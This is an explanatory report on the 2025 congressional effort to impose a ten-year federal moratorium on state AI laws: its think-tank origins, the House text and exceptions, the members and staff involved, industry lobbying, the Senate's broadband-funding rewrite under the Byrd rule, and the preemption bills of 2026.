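# Congressional staff and the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

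## What would the moratorium have done, and how did it get through the House?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The ban, soon known as the AI moratorium, took up a few pages of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ran to more than a thousand pages and contained President Trump's tax and spending plans. The moratorium never took effect, because the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from the bill.

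States legislated first. From May 2024, Utah required certain businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI. The same month, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a broader law on AI systems that carry a high risk of discrimination. California followed later that year with disclosure rules due to start in January 2026. Congress had passed no general AI law. Fortune (2025) reported that members had introduced scores of bills, but few had made real progress. The exception was the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025 and which covers only the publication of intimate images without consent.

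Preemption is when Congress overrides state law with federal law. Congress usually replaces the state rules with a national one. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an investigation of the moratorium by the newsletter Obsolete, cites trucking in 1994 and food labels in 1990 as examples. The House bill would have suspended the state rules without replacing them.

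The choice of a budget bill also matters, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans had 53 seats in 2025. A budget bill that follows the reconciliation procedure can pass the Senate by simple majority, but the Byrd rule excludes any provision that has no budget effect, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy aim. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A vice president in the chair could disregard the advice, but none had done so in 50 years, according to *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. The Byrd rule binds only the Senate, so the House could pass the moratorium without settling whether it complied.

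### From a think-tank proposal to a budget bill

The idea came from Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute. In *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, published in May 2024, he proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI rules while people learned which problems were real. His main model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access and discriminatory taxes on online commerce. Congress first passed that ban for three years and made it permanent in 2016.

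Thierer's version differed from what the House later passed. He wanted to restrain federal regulators as well as the states, with no new general-purpose AI agency, no licensing schemes and no open-ended liability for algorithms. He also wanted to exempt areas that states have traditionally run, such as education, insurance and law enforcement.

In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force on AI published its final report, with a chapter on preemption. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, later summarised that chapter in a statement included in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025), a record of a May 2025 hearing. By his account the task force saw both benefits and drawbacks in preemption, recommended a study, and advised Congress to be precise about definitions and scope if it did preempt. Pallone was attacking the moratorium, but a ten-year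 ban on a whole category of law is indeed far from a recommendation to study preemption. The task force's Republican co-chairman, Jay Obernolte of California, told a conference in February 2025 that "We can't preempt something with nothing," as Obsolete reported, but three months later he was the moratorium's main defender in committee.

On 3 April 2025, Thierer took the proposal to the House, filing comments with a working group of the Energy and Commerce Committee, which was chaired by Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) put full preemption first and offered the moratorium as a fallback if Congress failed to agree on a national framework. He named Colorado's law as a target. Five weeks later, the committee's budget text included a moratorium. Thierer has since said he wrote none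 of the bill's language, in an interview reproduced in R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

### Section 43201, clause by clause

The moratorium was in Section 43201 of the bill, and its first version appears in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025). The section began with funding. It would have given the Commerce Department $500 million, available until September 2035, to replace old business systems with commercial AI, adopt AI models and improve its cybersecurity.

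For ten years from enactment, no state or political subdivision could "enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Legislatures could still pass such laws, but few would do so if the laws couldn't be enforced. DLA Piper noted that it was unclear whether states could pursue violations committed during the ban after it ended.

The definitions made the ban very broad. An "AI system" was any data system, software, hardware, application, tool or utility that ran "in whole or in part" on AI. An "automated decision system" did not have to use AI. The term covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that issued a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making." An ordinary credit score would seem to fit this definition.

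What pulled the ban back was a list of exceptions, which the text calls a rule of construction. States could go on enforcing a law that:

- has the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI or helping people deploy it;
- has the primary purpose and effect of streamlining procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that AI spreads more easily;
- puts no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax and so on), unless the requirement comes from federal law, or from a general law that treats comparable non-AI systems the same way;
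- charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, cost-based and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

The list is hard to interpret because "and" joins its items. Read literally, it exempted a law only if the law met all four conditions, so it would not protect an even-handed civil rights statute, whose main purpose is not to promote AI. Most commentators instead read the items as alternatives, including Zweifel-Keegan in *Policy analysis*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and the lawyers at Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling. But if any one condition is enough, every law that charges no fee is exempt, and the ban covers almost nothing.

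Neither result is what the sponsors described. Obernolte told a hearing on 21 May that states could still apply consumer protection laws on fraud and deception to AI, so long as the laws did not single it out. That reading treats the third item as the real test, and a court might well have adopted it. A general fraud statute also arguably does not "regulate" AI at all, which would have put it outside the moratorium. Still, the point was open enough that *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from the R Street Institute, which supported the moratorium, listed it as a key question. The guide suggested that courts might resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour, because they start from a presumption against preemption.

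House Republicans revised the section before the floor vote. The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the measure, prints the version that passed in its *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The revised ban covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems "entered into interstate commerce". The last phrase ties the ban to Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. It does little to narrow the ban, since nearly all commercial AI crosses state lines, but it might have exempted rules on software that a state builds for its own use.

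The other, more substantive change let states enforce any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty." A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. The exemption didn't cover civil remedies, so a state could prosecute someone for a criminal deepfake, but a victim's right to sue under an AI-specific law remained in doubt. The revision kept the "and" but dropped "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system. It also made the $500 million available for one year less.

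### Two state laws under the text

The moratorium would clearly have blocked Colorado's AI Act, as both supporters and critics agreed. From February 2026, the Act was to require developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. That is a substantive requirement under state law, and it applies to AI systems because they are AI systems.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is a much harder case. It extends people's right to control the use of their identity to cover their voice, whether real or simulated. Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, listed it among laws that "could be preempted" because they specifically call out AI. But a rule against simulated voices can also apply to human impersonators, which makes it look like a general law that treats them and voice models alike. Maria Cantwell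 was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and her memo aimed to show how much state law the moratorium would override, so her use of "could" is some evidence that this law's status was uncertain.

Many laws would have survived in part. The same memo lists 17 states whose privacy laws let consumers opt out of profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts traits such as their health or finances. Zweifel-Keegan expected the moratorium to block those provisions and leave the rest of each privacy law standing, if courts could separate the two. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, agreed that California might reasonably claim an exception for its privacy law, but told reporters for The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) that relying on courts to accept that claim would be risky.

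This is a large part of why counts of the affected laws differ so much. Inside Global Tech wrote of "dozens" of state AI laws enacted in 2024 and 2025. The advocacy group Public Citizen, whose analysis Obsolete cited, found over 200 that the moratorium would probably preempt. Counting only statutes about AI gives a much smaller number than also including every privacy, election or procurement law with one clause on automated decisions.

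The largest figures are counts of bills that legislators had merely introduced. Thierer counted 743 AI-related bills in 2024 and more than 900 in the first three months of 2025. At the hearing on 21 May, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, put the number at over 1,000. Most bills in any legislature fail, so these totals show how busy the states were but give very little idea of what companies had to obey. The press also mixed up the two kinds of figure. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, for example, referred to about 1,000 AI bills "enacted or pending".

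### The patchwork argument

Supporters said that 50 states would produce 50 sets of rules, and that a start-up could not afford to follow them all. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, said in committee that big companies might have the resources to cope with a patchwork of state laws, but small ones would not. Some Democrats shared this worry. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had warned about a patchwork when he signed his state's AI law, and he backed a pause of two to four years. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts called the moratorium an "unprecedented giveaway" to the industry, but granted in the same speech that a patchwork is bad for business and consumers.

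The second argument was about competition with China. Guthrie had said in March that the United States must win the AI race and would lose ground if it chose to "regulate like Europe or California regulates." Obsolete answered that China already regulated AI more strictly than the United States did and was still closing the gap. That weakens the claim that regulation decides the race, but it doesn't prove that regulation has no drawbacks.

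Obsolete publicly asked the moratorium's supporters, who complained of a patchwork of "conflicting" state laws, to name two state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state bills and laws used 57 different definitions of AI. Differing definitions are a nuisance, but they are not a contradiction, and he gave no example of one. The nearest candidate was Colorado's requirement that employers keep hiring data to prove they had not discriminated, which seemed to clash with Californians' right to have their data deleted. But California's law makes an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep. In practice, a firm can usually follow the strictest rule everywhere, so the problem is the cost of compliance, which is real for a small company but much less serious than the talk of conflicting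 laws implied.

Opponents had a stronger reply, which was that no federal rule was ready to replace the blocked state laws. The 1998 internet tax moratorium is a weaker precedent than its admirers thought, because stopping some taxes left nobody unprotected, while blocking rules on automated hiring or medical decisions might. The earlier ban was also much shorter. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz of Texas telling a hearing in early May that Congress had enacted a ten-year internet tax moratorium in 1998, but the original term was three years. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also objected that early internet legislation often followed concrete evidence of conflicts between laws, whereas the AI moratorium would come before such evidence.

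The two sides disagreed most about whether a ban on state AI laws would lead Congress to pass a federal one. Obernolte thought it would force everyone to negotiate. He said states had grown attached to their own privacy laws, and their resistance had helped sink a federal privacy bill the year before, so it was better to prevent the same thing with AI. "No one wants this to be 10 years," he told the hearing. Trahan said Republican leaders had killed the privacy bill once the big technology companies began to lobby against it. If she was right, a ban would remove those companies' only reason to want a federal law.

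The text supports her reading. At the markup, Obernolte said the moratorium would apply only until Congress passed a law of its own, according to a summary of the session, *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025). But Section 43201 did not include that condition. The moratorium would have lasted ten years unless a later Congress passed a law ending it sooner.

### Passage through the House

Guthrie's House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text on Sunday 11 May 2025, two days before its markup, the meeting at which members debate, amend and vote on a bill. The same day, committee staff sent members a 16-page guide, *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025), which described the moratorium in one sentence and left out the exceptions. The committee also had to cut the deficit by at least $880 billion over ten years under the reconciliation procedure, and most of the guide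 concerned energy, the environment and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

The markup began at 2 p.m. on Tuesday 13 May and ran until 4:17 p.m. the next day. During the night, members reached the communications part, which included Section 43201. Pallone moved to strike the moratorium, calling it a "giveaway to big tech". Doris Matsui of California called it a "slap in the face to American consumers". Scott Peters, also a California Democrat, said preemption might be right for AI but ten years was too long.

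Democrats also argued that the ban was purely policy and would violate the Byrd rule in the Senate. Obernolte replied that the purpose of the section was to spend $500 million on federal computer systems, and that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of doing so. A week later, Joyce argued that if state rules held developers back, the tools the Commerce Department needed might never exist, or might cost taxpayers more. Zweifel-Keegan had expected this argument because the committee had paired the ban with the money, and predicted that critics would find it contrived. That criticism is hard to dispute, since the money was for one department's computers and the ban covered every state law on AI in the country.

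Pallone's amendment failed 24–29 in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which then voted 29–24 to send the communications part, unamended, to the Budget Committee. Press accounts of the votes differ in places, so these counts come from the committee's official record of actions, *Full Committee Markup* (2025).

Two days later, on 16 May, the Budget Committee voted down the whole package. The committee met again late on Sunday 18 May and approved it, with four Republicans abstaining, according to Hill Heat's *Markup of 2025 Budget Reconciliation Omnibus, Reconvened* (2025). The bill then went to the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate on the House floor. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the moratorium removed there but failed. The exemption for criminal penalties was added at this stage, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on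 State AI Laws*.

On 22 May the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, so a single Republican could have stopped it. Rivas's defeat meant the full House never voted separately on the moratorium, and taxes and spending drew far more attention than a ban that started on page 277. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who later became the moratorium's loudest critic in the House, voted for the bill.

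## Which members and congressional staff were behind it?

Three Republicans led the effort. Brett Guthrie put the moratorium into the House bill, Jay Obernolte helped write it, and Ted Cruz took it up in the Senate. Their aides must have done much of the work. Public records give the aides' job titles but very little about what each did on the provision.

### Guthrie, Obernolte and Cruz

As chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Guthrie decided what went into its budget text, and The Markup named him as the member who introduced the moratorium. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, a July 2025 review of the fight, also credits him with proposing it first. By that account, he quickly won over top leaders in the House, the Senate and the White House but had less success with ordinary Republican members. Once they began to object, he said,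 "We didn't socialize it throughout the Republican conference as well as we should've."

House leaders treated the moratorium as their own. In November 2025, Majority Leader Steve Scalise said, "We obviously tried on preemption in the One Big Beautiful Bill." The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, republished his remarks.

On the day the markup ended, Guthrie told a reporter that the moratorium's language had originated with Obernolte and members of the House AI task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). The task force was bipartisan, but the committee's Democrats fought the moratorium, so he presumably meant the task force's Republicans.

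Obernolte also spoke as if he had helped draft the text. When 40 state attorneys general objected to it, he replied that "we specifically carved out exemptions" for broad rules such as consumer protection, as quoted in Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025). Obernolte sat on both subcommittees that deal with AI but led neither, so he could supply language, but only Guthrie could put it in the committee's bill.

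Cruz may not have needed persuading. In early May, before the House text came out, he was already citing the internet tax moratorium at a hearing and planning his own AI bill, which Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Considers 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Enforcement* (2025) described as "pro-innovation". Politico reported that month that his bill would include a moratorium on state regulation, in an article cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. When a reporter asked Cruz on 14 May whether he was coordinating with House Republicans, he said only that they were "engaged in ongoing discussions". That leaves open whether the House gave him the idea or the two chairmen had planned it together.

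### The staff in the relevant posts

Members rarely write a provision like this alone. Committee staff usually work out what it should do, and nonpartisan lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel turn that policy into statutory language. Majority staff then write the memo that explains the text, brief their members on the likely objections, and negotiate changes before the floor vote. For a reconciliation bill, Senate aides from both parties also meet privately with the Senate parliamentarian, where the majority's aides argue that a provision complies with the Byrd rule and the minority's aides argue that it doesn't.

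Most of this work is not publicly recorded. A bill lists its sponsors but not its drafters, and legislative counsel keep their dealings with members and staff confidential. Even the memo sent to House members on 11 May came from "the majority staff" as a body, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*.

Printed hearing records at least list the committee aides who attended. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026) covers the hearing of 21 May 2025, which turned into a debate on the moratorium, and its *AI in the Everyday* (2025) covers a hearing on AI and communications two weeks later. For the Senate, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Commerce Committee Staff Updates for 119th Congress* lists the senior staff posts on Cruz's side for the Congress that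 began in January 2025. The names on the Democratic side come from a newsletter, AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026).

| Team | Republican (majority) staff | Democratic (minority) staff |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce, full committee | Megan Jackson, staff director; Sophie Khanahmadi, deputy staff director; Joel Miller, chief counsel | Tiffany Guarascio, staff director |
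| Its subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade | Giulia Leganski, chief counsel; Evangelos Razis and Natalie Hellman, professional staff | Lisa Hone, chief counsel |
| Its subcommittee on communications and technology | Kate Harper, chief counsel; John Lin, senior counsel; Elaina Murphy and Dylan Rogers, professional staff | Parul Desai, chief counsel |
| Senate Commerce | Brad Grantz, staff director; Nicole Christus, deputy staff director; Duncan Rankin, senior policy advisor | Lila Helms, staff director; Ali Nouri, senior policy director (titles as of March 2026) |

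Helms and Nouri may have held different posts in mid-2025, since the newsletter gives their titles only as of the following March.

None of this proves who wrote the text. The House hearings took place after the committee had published it, and the staff list for 21 May includes a clerk and a press assistant. Privacy Daily and IAPP attribute the House provision to members and don't name any aides.

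It isn't even clear which House team was most involved with the text. Section 43201 was in the communications part of the bill, which suggests Harper's team, but the commerce, manufacturing and trade subcommittee held the hearing on AI regulation, which suggests Leganski's. Jackson, Khanahmadi and Miller worked for the full committee and attended both hearings, so they could have received the text from either team. It could also have come from Obernolte's personal office, which would fit Guthrie's account best. Hearing records would not show this because they list only committee staff.

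In the Senate, too, it would be a guess to say that Rankin or the committee's economist, Bill Lucia, worked on the moratorium. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, an early report on the Senate version, attributes the rewriting to the committee as a whole. Rankin had worked for Cruz since 2019, first as a legislative assistant in his personal office. Lucia had been on the staff of the Senate Budget Committee, which is useful experience for a dispute over the Byrd rule.

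### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and several technology companies used the opportunity to ask for preemption. Obsolete compared their submissions:

- OpenAI wanted preemption together with a national framework that would be "purely voluntary".
- Meta wanted Congress to override any state law at odds with Trump's "pro-innovation agenda".
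- Google wanted a single set of national rules, in place of state ones, for frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose AI.
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, asked for a federal law to override state restrictions on developing models.
- TechNet, a trade association, suggested a moratorium on state legislation about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted".

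TechNet's request came closest to the House ban in Section 43201, but the ban went much further. It also covered the use of AI and would not have ended once Congress adopted national standards.

The industry was not united. Amazon complained of a patchwork of state rules but didn't explicitly ask for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic didn't mention preemption. Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to TechNet, so the association's request doesn't reliably show what each member wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later opposed the moratorium, which he called "far too blunt an instrument".

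Accounts differ on who started the push. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that it began as a coordinated effort by companies facing AI bills in several states. The consultant said the companies hoped to make other legislatures hesitate and never expected the idea to get so far. A tech lobbyist called the provision a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz rather than the largest companies. The lobbyist said the big firms wanted the same thing but worried that asking for it outright would look greedy. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that lobbied against the moratorium, said the turning point was the call for comments, and that Andreessen Horowitz and other tech lobbyists were "certainly pushing" preemption.

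The consultant and the lobbyist were anonymous, and at least two of these three people worked against the measure, which gave them some reason to present it as an industry project. There is better evidence for what happened after the text came out. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that a lobbyist for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pressing for the moratorium. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has funded heavily, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertisements supporting it. Large companies clearly backed the provision once it existed, but it is only an inference that they wrote it or asked Guthrie for it in this form.

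### Support in the White House

The White House officials most closely associated with AI policy were David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, who ran the science and technology office. IAPP's review reports that Guthrie won support at the top of the White House in 2025, but it doesn't name the people he persuaded.

The firmest evidence about Sacks and Kratsios dates from after the Senate vote. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the order instructed the holders of their two posts to draft legislation that would broadly preempt such laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety and states' own purchases of AI. This makes both men responsible for preemption as a policy but doesn't connect them to the wording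 of the House text seven months earlier.

### From the moratorium to the bills of 2026

In February 2026 Obernolte told an industry conference that the moratorium had been "very misunderstood", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He called it "a messaging amendment" that he had never expected to get out of committee, and said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. He said the point was that the federal government should "go first" and define which matters were left to the states.

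Some of this is believable. Many people, including the Republican senator John Cornyn, expected the provision to break the Senate's rules. Obernolte's broader view was also fairly consistent. Three months before the moratorium, he said that Congress couldn't preempt state laws without putting something in their place, and in 2026 he said again that preemption and federal rules belonged in the same bill.

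But "messaging amendment" is a strange description of what happened in May 2025. The moratorium was in the chairman's own text, not an amendment, and Republicans had the votes in committee, so nobody should have been surprised when it got through. Its backers also put more work into it than a gesture would need. They wrote detailed exceptions, revised them after talks with consumer groups, and prepared an argument that the ban was a budget measure. Obernolte himself called that argument "pretty straightforward" at the time.

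By March 2026 the White House had published a framework for a national AI law. It would leave states free to enforce general laws on fraud and child protection and to govern their own use of AI, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. This time a journalist named the aides involved. AI & Tech Brief reported that the policy leads for House Republicans were Cyrus Artz, senior policy adviser to Speaker Mike Johnson, and Bijan "BJ" Koohmaraie, Scalise's policy director. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, was the administration's lead staff negotiator and worked closely with Sacks and Kratsios. Sacks had just announced that he was leaving his post, though he would keep advising the administration. The newsletter expected Nouri to lead for Democrat Maria Cantwell, her party's main negotiator during both Republican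 attempts at preemption in 2025, the second of which was on a defence bill.

The newsletter contains no evidence that Artz, Koohmaraie and Baasch were involved in the events of the previous May. They worked for the House leadership and the White House, while the moratorium came out of a committee.

Obernolte, meanwhile, spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill preempting state AI laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan, who had opposed the moratorium, wrote that she was moved by the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model.

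The two released their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it would replace the state duties with federal ones. Large frontier developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. According to an explanatory document from Trahan's office, the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while letting state attorneys general enforce the new standards.

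Many people still disliked the draft. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from dealing with new harms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Obernolte's former task force co-chair Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Industry and labour groups objected too, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The White House was also rumoured to have worked on the priorities with Obernolte, but Zweifel-Keegan, in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, thought it unclear how much they had coordinated.

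The sponsors responded on 23 July by introducing a bill with narrower preemption, the FRONTIER Act, which incorporated feedback from critics of the June draft (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). The new clause would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers only in the areas the bill covers: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target, and states that laws protecting minors and rules on the use of AI would not be preempted.

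The House referred the bill to Guthrie's committee, among others. AI legislation in general was moving slowly. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

By early December 2026 there were three main proposals on frontier AI, and none of them would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

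- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Obernolte co-led the original FRONTIER Act but had not formally joined the version without preemption, although Trahan said the two were still talking.

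## How did Cruz's committee fit it to the Senate's budget rules?

The House text was unlikely to survive the Senate because its moratorium had so little to do with its spending. A policy can pass the Byrd rule if it is a necessary term or condition of federal spending, and Obernolte had described the moratorium that way in committee. But the ban applied to the states, which would get none of the House's $500 million. On 3 June 2025, Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the Senate he would challenge the ban under the rule. Cruz had already acknowledged that risk, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package*.

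Two days later, Cruz's committee released its own version, which attached the ban to money that states would actually receive. A committee aide told reporters that the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*. The article doesn't name the aide, but the statement is unusually direct evidence of the staff's intent.

### A condition on broadband money

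The money came from BEAD, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the fund and distributes it through 56 states and territories. By December 2024, NTIA had "obligated" the whole sum, meaning it had legally committed a share to each of them. But states could not spend the money on building networks until NTIA approved their final plans. On 6 June, the day after Cruz's text came out, the Commerce Department changed the rules and made states run another round of bidding. As a result, the federal government still held nearly all the money.

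The 5 June text, which the Transparency Coalition printed in full in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), would have worked like this:

1. Congress would add $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD money on infrastructure for AI as well as for broadband.
2. For ten years, NTIA could not obligate BEAD money to any state that was enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.
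3. Each state would certify to NTIA that it was complying.
4. If a state broke the condition, NTIA could "deobligate" its grant, which means cancelling the commitment and taking the money back.

Only enforcing an AI law would have been a breach, so a state could pass as many as it liked. The exceptions largely followed the House's list, including the troublesome "and" between its items, but the House's late exemption for laws with criminal penalties was gone. (The final wording, at the end of June, turned most of the list into alternatives with "or".)

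The first Senate draft also changed less than it appeared to. One subsection withheld money from states that didn't comply, but the next banned every eligible state from enforcing its AI laws, whether or not it took any new money. In an article later that month, the Center for American Progress described the draft as a standalone preemption measure much like the House's, and unlikely to survive the Byrd rule for the same reason.

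### Two approvals and a rewrite

Cruz's staff revised the text before the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled on it. They renamed the "moratorium" a "temporary pause" and limited it to states to which NTIA obligated BEAD money after the bill became law.

The revision also set aside $25 million of the $500 million for NTIA to negotiate master services agreements, bulk contracts that would get states discounts on AI infrastructure. A state would have to use those contracts or find terms at least as good. People familiar with the review told Axios (2025) that this set-aside helped the provision survive. Presumably it helped because a rule about buying cheaply is an ordinary grant condition, and the pause was now another condition alongside it.

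The same article credits the approval to new scores from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost. The Senate Commerce Committee's first summary, *Budget Reconciliation Title Section-by-Section*, listed the CBO estimate as pending. Its revised summary gave a preliminary estimate of $500 million in extra spending over ten years. That figure shows a budget effect for the grants but not for the pause on state laws, which is why the pause had to qualify as a condition of the grants.

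MacDonough's first approval, which meant the moratorium needed only a simple majority, became public on Saturday 21 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). The committee published the revised text on Wednesday 25 June, and that night MacDonough met Cruz and Cantwell to discuss it again.

On Thursday 26 June, Cantwell told reporters that the parliamentarian had asked for a rewrite, but added "I don't know what they said", according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the pause, also understood that MacDonough had reopened her review, which he called "unusual but wonderful". The problem was which funds the text tied to the pause, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause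 review* (2025). Cruz's spokesperson declined to discuss private consultations and accused the Democrats of wishful thinking.

On Friday 27 June, Senate Republicans released another version, and MacDonough approved the provision a second time. "The issue is settled," Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Nobody published MacDonough's advice, so the evidence that she asked for a rewrite is secondhand. But the new version changed the clauses Democrats had complained about, which makes Cantwell's account much more believable.

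### $500 million or $42.5 billion?

Cruz maintained that the pause was voluntary. A state had to accept it "if - and only if" it chose to take part of the $500 million in new money, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary from his side. *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) quotes his office as saying that CBO had confirmed the condition applied only to the new money. But CBO estimates costs, and its estimate wouldn't bind a court or the Commerce Department in interpreting the provision.

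Cantwell argued that the text put the whole $42.5 billion at risk. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she used the example of Utah, which already had AI disclosure laws. NTIA had obligated $317 million to the state. By her reading, even if Utah wanted none of the new money, it would have to certify that it was not enforcing those laws before it could pass any of the $317 million on to the companies building its networks. NTIA could also cancel the grant and offer it again with the pause attached.

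In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, checked both claims against the text that MacDonough first approved. They agreed with Cruz that the ban on obligating money to non-compliant states covered only new obligations. But the clause on taking money back had no such limit and let the Commerce Department withdraw any "grant funds awarded" to a state that broke the pause. A state that accepted a small share of the $500 million and later broke the pause, even by accident, could therefore lose its entire BEAD grant.

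A state that refused the new money could still face the pause. If the department cancelled the state's old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the pause to get that money back.

So Cruz's description of this version was wrong. Cantwell was right about the power to take money back, but her claim that Utah's money would freeze at once was less certain. That claim relied on a clause about money "obligated for expenditures" of states and their subgrantees, the companies and other bodies that build the networks. The Center for American Progress also thought NTIA could read the clause as covering payments from states to subgrantees, but Bullock and Arnold read it more narrowly.

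The rewrite fixed part of this. Under the last wording, in the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, the pause and the certification applied only to states that took some of the new $500 million, so a state that refused it could keep both its grant and its AI laws. But the power to withdraw "grant funds" was still not limited to the new money, so a state that took any of it also risked losing its existing grant.

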